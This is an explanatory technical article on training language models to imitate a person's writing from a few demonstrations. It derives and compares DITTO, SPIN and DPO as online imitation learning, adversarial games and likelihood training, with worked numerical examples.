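# Training a language model to prefer a person's demonstrations over its own samples, seen as online imitation learning

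## The training recipe and the terms it uses

Companies train large language models for general use, and the models' prose tends not to sound like any particular person's. A person who wants a model to write as they do can describe their style in a prompt or supply some of their own writing for the model to train on. One way to do that training is to treat each of the person's texts as better than anything the model writes for the same prompt. The model learns from these comparisons while it keeps generating new text to serve as the worse side. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called DITTO that works from fewer than ten texts. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same loss to 50,000 prompts, under the name SPIN.

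### Seventy comparisons from seven emails

Suppose a person supplies seven emails, each paired with the request it fulfills, such as "write to the landlord about the boiler." The request is the prompt, and the email together with its prompt is a demonstration. The person need not have written the email from scratch. In a user study by Shaikh and colleagues, participants could start from GPT-4 drafts, and they often changed nearly half of the draft.

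The model now writes ten replies to each prompt, and every email ranks above all ten replies to its own prompt. That makes ten comparisons for each of the seven emails, or 7 × 10 = 70 in all. The model's reply, the lower-ranked side of each comparison, is called the negative.

After a few rounds of updates the model writes differently, so sampling ten new replies per prompt gives another 70 comparisons. Shaikh and colleagues trained for 40 steps on seven texts per author, with ten negatives for each text, and drew new samples every ten steps. Four rounds of sampling at those settings give 280 comparisons between a demonstration and a reply, and DITTO adds pairs that rank later model samples above earlier ones. Sampling can produce any number of comparisons, but the number of emails is limited, and all 280 comparisons use one of the same seven texts as the preferred one.

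In an ordinary preference dataset, an annotator reads two answers and picks one. Here nobody reads the replies, and the origin of each text decides which is preferred. Shaikh and colleagues justify this by taking the person's own standard as the measure of quality, so that the person's writing scores at least as high on average as any model's. They acknowledge that this ranking need not hold for every pair. The model's sixth attempt at the boiler email may be better than the original, but training will still lower its probability.

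### The model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response y given the prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns a situation into a distribution over actions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats each token as an action and the text so far as the situation, while Shaikh and colleagues treat the whole response as a single action.

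These probabilities are tiny, so the formulas use their logarithms. An email of 150 tokens, each with a probability of about one in four, has a log-probability of about −208.

The simplest way to train on the seven emails is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which minimises the average of −log π(y|x) over the demonstrations. This directly targets only the probability of the emails, which it raises. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, other texts must become less likely, but the loss doesn't determine which ones. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the one the demonstrations came from. DITTO starts with a short run of SFT and then trains on comparisons.

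### From comparisons to a loss

To learn from a comparison, a training method needs some link between the quality of two responses and the chance that one beats the other. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a numerical reward r(x, y) and sets the probability that y₁ beats y₂ at

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

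where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters: adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older procedure, uses this model in two stages. It first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trains the policy to earn high reward without moving far from where it started. The objective of that second stage is

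$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here π_ref is the reference model, a copy of the language model used as the baseline for measuring change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*: the reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

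Their paper also removed the need for two stages. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by e^(r/β), then rescales so that everything sums to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

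The rescaling factor Z(x) is a sum over every possible response and hopeless to compute, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss. For a winner y^w and a loser y^l it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^l \mid x)} \right),$$

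averaged over all pairs. The KL penalty no longer appears as a term of its own; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it enters through the reference model.

The first fraction measures how far training has raised the email's probability above the reference model's figure, and β times its logarithm is the email's implicit reward. The second does the same for the model's reply. Their difference goes through σ to become the Bradley–Terry probability that the email wins, and the minus log makes a low probability expensive. Take the boiler email and one reply, with invented log-probabilities and β at 0.05, the value Shaikh and colleagues used:

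| | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Change | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email (winner) | −208 | −198 | +10 | +0.5 |
| Reply (loser) | −120 | −126 | −6 | −0.3 |

The email's implicit reward is higher by 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. The implied probability that the email is preferred is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. Before training, the policy and reference are the same model, so both implicit rewards are zero, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69.

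The policy in the table still assigns a much higher log-probability to its own reply (−126) than to the email (−198). This doesn't affect the loss, which depends only on how much each log-probability has changed from the reference model. The loss also doesn't require the email's probability to rise. If the email's log-probability had fallen by 4, to −212, and the reply's by 20, to −140, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −1.0. The difference would still be 0.8, so the loss would be the same. SFT would give the two outcomes different losses, because its loss depends only on the email's probability.

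Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a weight of β times σ(loser's implicit reward − winner's). For the pair in the table, the σ factor is 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly count for less and less. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. A larger β makes the σ factor fall sooner. With β at 0.5, the same changes in probability would give a lead of 8 and a factor of about 0.0003, so the pair would have almost no further effect. With β at 0.05, the log-probabilities have to change ten times as much for the factor to fall that far.

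DITTO keeps the reference model fixed throughout. SPIN freezes it for one iteration and then replaces it with the newly trained policy. In *NeMo-Aligner*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this loop for their training toolkit.

### Imitation learning and the two senses of "online"

Imitation learning studies how to learn a task from recordings of an expert, without a score that measures how well the learner is doing. It developed around problems such as driving and robot control, where showing the right behaviour is easier than writing a formula for it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, count text generation among the applications of imitation learning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

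The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains the learner to predict what the expert did in each situation the expert met. For language models, this is called SFT. Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores best, then trains a policy to maximise that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, skip the separate search for a reward. They train a discriminator to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and train the learner to produce behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. This approach is known as adversarial imitation.

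In behaviour cloning, the learner trains only on situations the expert reached. One mistake can put it in a situation the expert never reached, where another mistake is more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a learner that errs with probability ε per step in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of its own. If ε is 0.001 and T is 100, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent.

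Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The learner trains on recordings of the expert and then acts for itself. The expert labels each situation the learner reached with the right action. These labels join the dataset, the learner trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. The expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to T, provided the expert could recover quickly from a wrong move. Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, with a human supplying the steering corrections.

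If DAgger were applied to the seven emails, the person would have to keep reading the model's half-written drafts as the model changed, supplying the next word wherever a draft departed from what they would have written. In this recipe, the person provides only the seven emails, and the model generates all the new text after that.

The word "online" has two senses here. Foster and colleagues use it in DAgger's sense, for a learner that can query the expert during training. Shaikh and colleagues call DITTO online imitation learning because the model keeps generating new samples, although the demonstrations never change. Ho and Ermon's learner likewise keeps sampling its own behaviour but can't ask the expert for more data. From here on, "online" means that the learner trains on fresh samples of its own and a fixed set of demonstrations.

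DAgger's guarantee therefore does not carry over, because it depends on labels that the recipe never collects. Swamy and colleagues add that the idea of learning to recover fits language models poorly anyway, because a model that can only append tokens cannot take back a bad sentence. The weakness DAgger was meant to fix may also be milder than the T²ε figure implies. Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses, can match DAgger's growth rate when the expert is deterministic and every step uses the same parameters. They also show that, without further assumptions about the policies, querying the expert does not improve the worst case.

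### Three readings of the same loss

There are three explanations of what fresh samples are for if they bring no new information from the person. Shaikh and colleagues see the method as online imitation with a learned reward, in which the model learns from the comparisons what the person values and then optimizes for it. Chen and colleagues see an adversarial game, in which each new model learns to tell the person's texts from its predecessor's, and training stops when the two are indistinguishable. Swamy and colleagues' results support a third view, that the method is an indirect form of maximum likelihood training. On this view, the samples carry no information about the person, and training moves the model toward the same result as SFT.

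The game, likelihood and reward readings can share a loss and still lead to different predictions. Training should converge to the person's own distribution of texts under the game reading, and to the same result as SFT under the likelihood reading. A policy that pursues a learned reward could converge elsewhere, perhaps on writing the person would rate above their own. Samples from old checkpoints are useful evidence about a reward but stale opponents in a game, while under the likelihood reading the choice of negatives should not change where training converges. The readings differ most on overfitting when there are only seven emails to learn from. A model that matched those seven texts perfectly would only recite them, so the game and likelihood readings both need something to stop training early. Under the reward reading, what the model learns from the seven emails might still apply to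 an eighth prompt.

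## The case that it is online imitation with a learned reward

Shaikh and colleagues assume that the person judges replies by some reward r(x, y), which nobody can observe directly, and that the person's own writing earns the highest average reward of any policy. The seven emails are therefore evidence about r. If training can recover r from them, the model can write replies that score well on prompts the person never answered.

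### Fitting a reward while the policy changes

The derivation sets up two optimisation problems, or "players", that depend on each other. The reward player fits r to a set of comparisons. The policy player trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\min_{r}\; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}^{\pi}, r), \qquad \max_{\pi}\; \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, r).$$

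Here 𝓛 is the Bradley–Terry loss, 𝒥_KL is the penalised objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and 𝒟^π is the set of comparisons. The superscript π indicates that the policy generates at least one of the two outputs in each comparison, so the data change whenever the policy does.

A reward fitted once, to the first batch of replies, would capture only how the person's emails differ from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model's emails to the landlord all include "I hope this message finds you well", a cliché that Shaikh and colleagues found more often in GPT-4's emails than in DITTO's. A reward could order all 70 pairs correctly by penalising only that phrase. Once the policy drops the phrase, this reward no longer separates its replies from the person's emails, and finding the remaining differences requires new samples.

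*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) developed this two-player form for simulated robots. In its game, the reward has to reproduce a set of rankings between behaviours, where a behaviour is what a policy does on average. A ranking can place the expert above the learner or one imperfect behaviour above another. Adversarial imitation is the special case that uses only expert-over-learner rankings and a loss that maximises the gap in reward between the two.

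The game also needs an order of play. Sikchi and colleagues treat it as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, allowing for the follower's best response. DITTO's derivation makes the reward the leader:

$$\min_{r} \Big\{ -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)\sim \mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big)\big] \;\;\text{s.t.}\;\; \pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi', r) \Big\}.$$

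Sikchi and colleagues tried both orders, training the reward on samples from every policy so far when the reward led, and on only the current policy's samples when the policy led. Partway through training a simulated one-legged hopper, they switched to demonstrations of hopping backwards. The policy-led version adapted faster, because the reward-led version had to unlearn its old rankings. When they instead made the hopper 20% heavier, the reward-led version adapted faster. DITTO mixes current and old samples, with most of the weight on current ones.

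Sikchi and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's when the game reaches equilibrium. Their proof uses a regression loss that pulls the reward of the lower-ranked behaviour towards zero and that of the higher-ranked behaviour towards a fixed number. DITTO instead uses the Bradley–Terry loss on individual pairs, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

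### Replacing the reward with the policy

Solving the constrained problem directly would require training a policy to convergence for every candidate reward. The closed-form solution behind DPO avoids this because it gives the reward in terms of its best policy π*, as β log π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) + β log Z(x). Shaikh and colleagues mistakenly give the last term a minus sign in their main derivation, but this doesn't affect the loss because the term cancels.

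Each reward has exactly one best policy, and two rewards share a best policy only if they differ by a constant for each prompt. A search over policies therefore covers the same ground as a search over rewards. Substituting the formula for r into the reward player's loss gives DITTO's objective:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y^w,y^l)\sim\mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi;\, x, y^w, y^l)\big].$$

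This is the DPO loss with a dataset that changes with the policy. One network serves as both the policy and the reward model, so every update to the policy also updates its implicit reward. The argument doesn't depend on DPO, though. Shaikh and colleagues point out that one could use a separate reward model and improve the policy against it with a few steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

Robot control research has also derived rewards from policies. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) first clones the expert, then derives a reward for which the clone would be optimal. Apart from terms that don't affect the best policy, that reward is β times the log of the ratio between the clone's probability for an action and a prior policy's. Ideally it is zero or higher for actions the expert took, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in situations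 the expert never met. The reward is then held fixed while the policy practises. A robot that drifts into an unfamiliar situation gets no reward there, which encourages the policy to return to situations the expert knew.

Much of this benefit disappears when the learner is a language model and a whole email counts as one action. The email ends the episode, so there is no later situation to return from. If the penalty and the prior stay the same, the best policy for the clone's reward is the clone itself, so training would return the SFT model. A weaker penalty would only exaggerate the differences between the SFT model and the prior. DITTO needs another source of signal and gets it by comparing the demonstrations with its own samples, which Watson and colleagues' method does not do.

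*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts their approach to fine-tuning large behaviour models, the counterpart in control to large language models.

### The algorithm and its settings

DITTO starts from Mistral 7B Instruct, an open model already trained to follow instructions. Shaikh and colleagues train it with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. For a handful of authors, they also tried training all the weights and saw no significant difference.

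The first stage is SFT on the seven texts, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of four. It stops when the loss on a batch gets close to 1.00, so that the model does not memorise the texts before the comparisons begin. If this is the usual average loss per token, a typical token in the emails now has a probability of about e⁻¹, or 0.37, and a 150-token email has a log-probability of about −150.

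The 40 DPO updates come next. Before each block of ten updates, the model samples ten new replies per prompt at temperature 1.0, which leaves its probabilities unaltered. Each update uses about 24 comparisons, with β at 0.05 and a much lower learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

Each batch contains three sorts of comparison:

| Comparison | Winner | Loser | Share of batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Demonstration | Reply from the latest round of sampling | 70% |
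| Replay | Demonstration | Reply from an earlier round | 20% |
| Intermodel | Reply from a later round | Reply from an earlier round | 10% |

Forty batches of 24 make 960 comparisons. If the shares held throughout, a demonstration would win 864 of them, or about 123 for each of the seven emails. But the shares can't hold in the first round, because there are no earlier replies to use.

Shaikh and colleagues chose these settings with a random search on one author from each of their two collections. They tried resampling every one, five or ten updates, and chose ten. One author per collection is too few to show that older samples work better, but they found no sign that samples must be regenerated after every update. Training on seven demonstrations took about 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT alone.

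DITTO freezes the reference model mainly to limit overfitting. The paper's text describes this model as the one after SFT, but its pseudocode uses the one from before SFT. The choice affects the size of the first updates. Suppose SFT raises the boiler email's log-probability from −208 to −150 and leaves a sampled reply's unchanged. With the model from before SFT as the reference, the email already leads the reply by 0.05 × 58 = 2.9, and the σ factor that weights the update is 0.05. With the model after SFT, the lead is zero and the factor is 0.5, so the first update on that pair is about ten times as strong. The real difference would probably be smaller, because SFT usually also raises the probability of the replies sampled after it.

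### Ranking the model's samples by age

DITTO draws its comparisons from a single ranking, with the demonstrations first, then the replies from the latest round of sampling, then those from each earlier round in turn. Ranking the model's own samples this way also assumes that each round of training improves the policy. Shaikh and colleagues say that they can't guarantee this but that models tended to improve in practice. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates were 31.5% higher in relative terms after four rounds than after one. However, they were 3.4% lower after two rounds than after one, and they fell again beyond six. When quality drops, the intermodel comparisons between those rounds train the model on the wrong order. Intermodel comparisons make up only a tenth of each batch, which limits the harm.

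The idea of ranking a learner's own attempts without asking anyone to judge them comes from D-REX, the method introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019). D-REX clones a demonstrator and then runs the clone at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its normal action otherwise. D-REX ranks the runs by noise level, with the least noisy on top, and fits a reward to the ranking using a Bradley–Terry-style pairwise loss. It then trains a new policy on that reward. The Atari experiments used five noise levels with 20 runs at each, which gave 100 ranked runs from ten demonstrations.

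Ranking bad attempts against each other provides more information about the reward. Brown and colleagues show that a reward can make the expert's policy optimal and still give the same score to a poor policy and a terrible one. A ranking that includes both of those policies rules such a reward out. They also calculate that each random constraint on the true reward halves the range of possible rewards, so seven constraints remove 99% of it. However, neither D-REX nor DITTO has random constraints on the true reward. DITTO's 960 comparisons reuse the same seven emails and 280 replies, so they narrow the range far less than 960 random constraints would.

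A language model needs a different way of producing worse attempts, because random tokens would quickly turn an email into gibberish, and a learned reward could penalise gibberish without capturing anything about the person's style. DITTO instead uses earlier versions of the model, whose replies are fluent but less like the person's. Brown and colleagues prove that, with high probability, more noise means worse performance if the clone starts out well above random. They also found a nearly steady decline in tests on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. DITTO has no comparable proof that earlier checkpoints are worse. Even the assumption about noise may fail in more complex domains, as *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out.

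D-REX also fits its reward once, before the new policy starts training. The policy can then reach situations in which the reward was never tested, a weakness that *Imitating the Imperfect* also raises. DITTO's resampling is meant to address this by testing the implicit reward in each round on what the model currently writes.

### From better on average to better in every pair

The ranking compares average rewards, but the loss requires a labeled winner in every pair. Suppose the person's emails earn a reward of 1 or 3 and the model's replies earn 0 or 2, each equally often. The emails are better by 1 on average, but one of the four possible pairings has an email worth 1 and a reply worth 2. DITTO labels the email the winner in all four pairings, whereas a judge who followed the Bradley–Terry model with these rewards would choose the email 67% of the time.

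Shaikh and colleagues defend the step with three arguments, one of which is that it works and others have done it. D-REX, for example, labels individual runs by the noise level that produced them.

The argument also uses Jensen's inequality. The function −log σ is convex, so its average over many pairs is at least as large as its value at the average lead. In the example, the loss at the average lead of 1 is 0.31, while the average loss over the four pairings is 0.50. Training on pairs therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss at the average lead, which is the loss that the ranking of averages justifies.

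Minimising an upper bound on a loss can still lead to a different reward than minimising the loss itself. If all the rewards in the example were ten times larger, the bound would still hold. The loss at the average lead would fall almost to zero, but the average loss over the pairings would rise to about 2.5, because the mislabelled pair would now be wrong by 10.

The remaining defence is the most informative. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, in *RLVF* (2024), consider pairs in which one policy always writes the winner and another always writes the loser. Imagine seeing an email by the person and a reply by the model without knowing who wrote which. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person wrote y and the model wrote y′ is

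$$\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_E(y \mid x)\,\pi(y' \mid x) + \pi_E(y' \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_E(y' \mid x)}{\pi(y' \mid x)}\right),$$

where π_E is the person's distribution over replies. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, so labelling pairs by their origin is statistically consistent after all. Stephan and colleagues confirmed it on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where fitting 100 million such pairs recovered the predicted reward.

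But the reward in this formula is the log of the density ratio, the person's probability of writing a response divided by the model's. It measures how characteristic a text is of the person, which may differ from how much the person likes it. If someone signs off with "cheers" ten times as often as the model does, the word adds about 2.3 to the reward, even if they type it only out of habit. A sentence they would admire but never think of writing gets a low reward.

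The density ratio would track the person's taste if they wrote like a KL-penalised policy, with the probability of each reply proportional to its probability under the reference model times e^(r/β). The log ratio between the person and the reference model would then equal r/β plus a constant. Shaikh and colleagues instead assume that the person maximises average reward. If one reply were best, such a person would write it every time, and the demonstrations would give no information about how the other replies compare.

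Stephan and colleagues also derive the best policy under this reward. When the losing samples come from the reference model, the best policy's probabilities are the reference model's multiplied by the density ratio raised to the power 1/β, then rescaled. With β at 1, this is the person's distribution. With a smaller β, the policy exaggerates whatever sets the person apart from the reference model, so it can maximise the learned reward without writing as the person does. Suppose the person opens with a joke 60% of the time and the reference model does so 50% of the time. At DITTO's β of 0.05, the exponent is 20, and the best policy would joke about 3,300 times for every time it didn't. DITTO may stay far from this extreme, because it makes only 40 small updates and changes its samples every ten.

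### What the updates leave out

In DITTO's objective, the policy both determines the implicit rewards in the loss and generates the replies over which the loss is averaged. But the algorithm treats each batch of replies as fixed data during training, so the gradient includes only the policy's effect on the rewards.

Ding, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *SAIL*, separate the two effects for online preference training, where the model writes both responses and a judge picks the winner. Their decomposition is simpler for DITTO's current comparisons, because the winner y^E is a fixed demonstration. With ℓ for the loss on one pair,

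$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ell(y^E, y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\nabla \ell(y^E, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\ell(y^E, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big].$$

DITTO uses only the first term on the right, the ordinary DPO gradient. The term it omits would make high-loss replies less likely. These are replies whose implicit reward is close to or above the demonstration's, so the omitted term would train the policy to write replies whose implicit reward is well below the demonstration's.

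Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the person's email and a generic reply, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The demonstration is always the email. When the policy also writes the email, the pair is a tie and its loss is 0.69. Once training has raised the email's implicit reward, the loss is lower when the policy writes the generic reply. With β at 0.05, the full objective is lowest when the policy writes the email about 78% of the time. Beyond that point, the more frequent ties raise the average loss by more than the email's growing lead in implicit reward lowers it. DITTO's updates keep raising the email's probability towards 100%, because ties contribute no gradient and every generic reply leads to an update that favors the email.

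So the algorithm does not solve the two-player problem as written. In this example that helps imitation, because the person always writes the email and the exact solution would stop short of matching them. Sikchi and colleagues take a similar shortcut to save computation, ignoring how the follower's best response changes as the leader moves. Ding and colleagues argue that ignoring this dependence biases training in their setting, and they report better results than existing iterative methods. Their result may not hold for DITTO, where one side of most pairs is a text that the policy did not write.

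More recent work keeps the dependence in the equations. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from Ding and colleagues' objective and optimises for the worst case over a range of possible judges, in case the assumed one is wrong. A version for demonstrations could allow for pairs in which the model's reply is better than the demonstration. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the objective from pairs to ranked lists and writes out both parts of the gradient. DITTO already has a ranked list, from the demonstrations down to the oldest samples, but splits it into pairs for training.

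## The case that it is an adversarial game that ends when model and data match

Chen and colleagues derive almost the same loss as DITTO without assuming that anyone is maximising a reward. They start with the task of telling a demonstration from a model's reply to the same prompt. Each new model learns to do this with the previous model's replies, until no test can distinguish those replies from the demonstrations.

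### Deriving SPIN's loss

Each round has two players. The main player is a discriminator f(x, y), which gives a high score to text that looks as if it came from the data. The opponent is π_t, the language model after t rounds, which writes the negatives. The simplest aim for the main player is to make the demonstrations' average score exceed the opponent's by as much as possible. But that aim has no limit, because doubling every score doubles the gap. Chen and colleagues therefore put the gap through the logistic loss, which flattens out as the gap grows:

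$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}_t}\; \mathbb{E}_{y^E \sim \pi_E,\; y \sim \pi_t}\big[-\log \sigma\big(f(x,y^E) - f(x,y)\big)\big].$$

Here π_E is the distribution the demonstrations are drawn from, and 𝓕_t is the set of discriminators allowed in round t. The argument would also work with other convex, decreasing losses, but only the logistic loss makes the result resemble DPO.

The opponent then tries to write replies that the new discriminator scores highly, without moving too far from π_t:

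$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t\big).$$

This is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with f in place of the reward and π_t as the reference model. It therefore has the same kind of solution:

$$\hat{\pi}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At this point the discriminator and the policy could still be separate networks, and there may be no language model that matches the solution exactly. Chen and colleagues deal with both problems by allowing only discriminators built from a language model π_θ:

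$$\mathcal{F}_t = \left\{ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \right\}.$$

When such a discriminator goes into the formula for the opponent, π_t cancels and π_θ is left. The language model inside the discriminator is already the opponent's best response to it. This is true of every discriminator in the set, even a badly trained one, so training the discriminator also produces the next opponent. No reinforcement learning step is needed. The loss becomes

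$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SPIN}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^E \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^E \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)\right],$$

which is the DPO loss with the demonstration as winner, the opponent's reply as loser and the opponent itself as the reference model. The algorithm samples a reply to every prompt from π_t, minimises this loss, copies the result into the opponent's place and repeats. Chen and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that the process stops only when the model matches the data.

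### How SPIN differs from DITTO

Chen and colleagues started from a version of Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had already fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues. They took 50,000 prompts from the same set and sampled one reply to each. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's replies, which doubled the dataset to 100,000 pairs. With two passes over the data in batches of 64, the first round makes about 1,560 updates and each later round about 3,125, while DITTO makes 40 in total. They kept β at 0.1 until the fourth and last round, when they raised it to 5.0 because the model was close to convergence.

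SPIN replaces its reference model every round, while DITTO keeps its reference fixed. In SPIN, all implicit rewards therefore return to zero at the start of each round, and every pair starts with a σ factor of 0.5, however well earlier rounds had separated it.

The game interpretation depends on this replacement. If the model that writes the negatives already matches the person, winners and losers come from the same distribution, and the best discriminator gives every response the same score. With implicit rewards, equal scores mean that the policy equals the reference model. In SPIN, the reference is the model that has just matched the person, so training does not change it. In DITTO, the reference is the starting model, so minimising the loss exactly would undo the training. DITTO's 40 small updates probably stop well short of that, but the game defined by its loss does not end in a match.

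### One network or two

In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the discriminator and the policy are separate networks. Ho and Ermon merged the two steps of inverse reinforcement learning into a single game, as *RAIL* (2017) explains. With a cost to minimise in place of a reward, *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes the game as

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big].$$

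D(s, a) is the discriminator's probability that the learner, rather than the expert, took action a in situation s. The learner acts for a while, and the discriminator takes a gradient step to better distinguish the learner's actions from the expert's. The learner's policy then takes a reinforcement learning step with log D as the cost, plus a term that favours randomness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that at equilibrium, D is 0.5 everywhere and the learner is indistinguishable from the expert. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) rates GAIL as more sample-efficient than behaviour cloning. That would matter for someone with only seven emails as demonstrations, but GAIL's advantage comes from control tasks, where a learner has to recover from its own mistakes.

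GAIL's discriminator scores each action separately, while SPIN's compares two whole responses. Chen and colleagues note that SPIN's loss resembles that of the relativistic GAN, which Jolicoeur-Martineau proposed in 2018. A GAN, or generative adversarial network, pairs a generator with a discriminator that is trained to distinguish generated samples from real ones. The original GAN's discriminator classifies each sample separately, whereas the relativistic GAN's loss depends on how much higher the real sample scores than the generated one.

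Using one network saves memory and removes the reinforcement learning step, which is often the least stable part of training. It also avoids having to keep two networks evenly matched.

In principle, SPIN's restriction on discriminators loses no generality, because any score can be written as β times a log ratio plus a constant for each prompt. In practice, a trait can be easier to recognise than to reproduce, just as most people can recognise a friend's handwriting but couldn't forge it. A separate discriminator could first learn to detect the trait and then reward the policy's better attempts at it. SPIN's discriminator can learn to detect the trait only by changing the model's output probabilities.

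SPIN also doesn't check the new model's own outputs during a round, whereas GAIL's discriminator keeps scoring new behaviour from the learner. The new model trains only on the demonstrations and on replies that older models generated. An update could therefore lower the probability of both texts in a pair and raise that of a third reply that no discriminator has scored. SPIN can correct this only in the next round, and only if the third reply appears among the new samples.

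### What the best discriminator measures

The discriminator's best possible score can be worked out exactly. Take two possible replies, A and B. A pair with A as the demonstration and B as the model's reply turns up with probability a = π_E(A)π_t(B), and the reverse pair with probability b = π_E(B)π_t(A). If d is the score of A minus the score of B, these pairs add

$$-a \log \sigma(d) - b \log \sigma(-d)$$

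to the loss. The slope of this expression is bσ(d) − aσ(−d), which is zero when e^d = a/b. So the best gap is

$$d = \log \frac{a}{b} = \log \frac{\pi_E(A)}{\pi_t(A)} - \log \frac{\pi_E(B)}{\pi_t(B)}.$$

The best discriminator scores each reply by the log of the density ratio, log π_E(y|x)/π_t(y|x), plus any term that depends only on the prompt, because this gives the best gap for all pairs at once. Bayes' rule gave the same log ratio for DITTO's comparisons. Chen and colleagues prove that this discriminator is best for SPIN, and *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for a discriminator with its own network.

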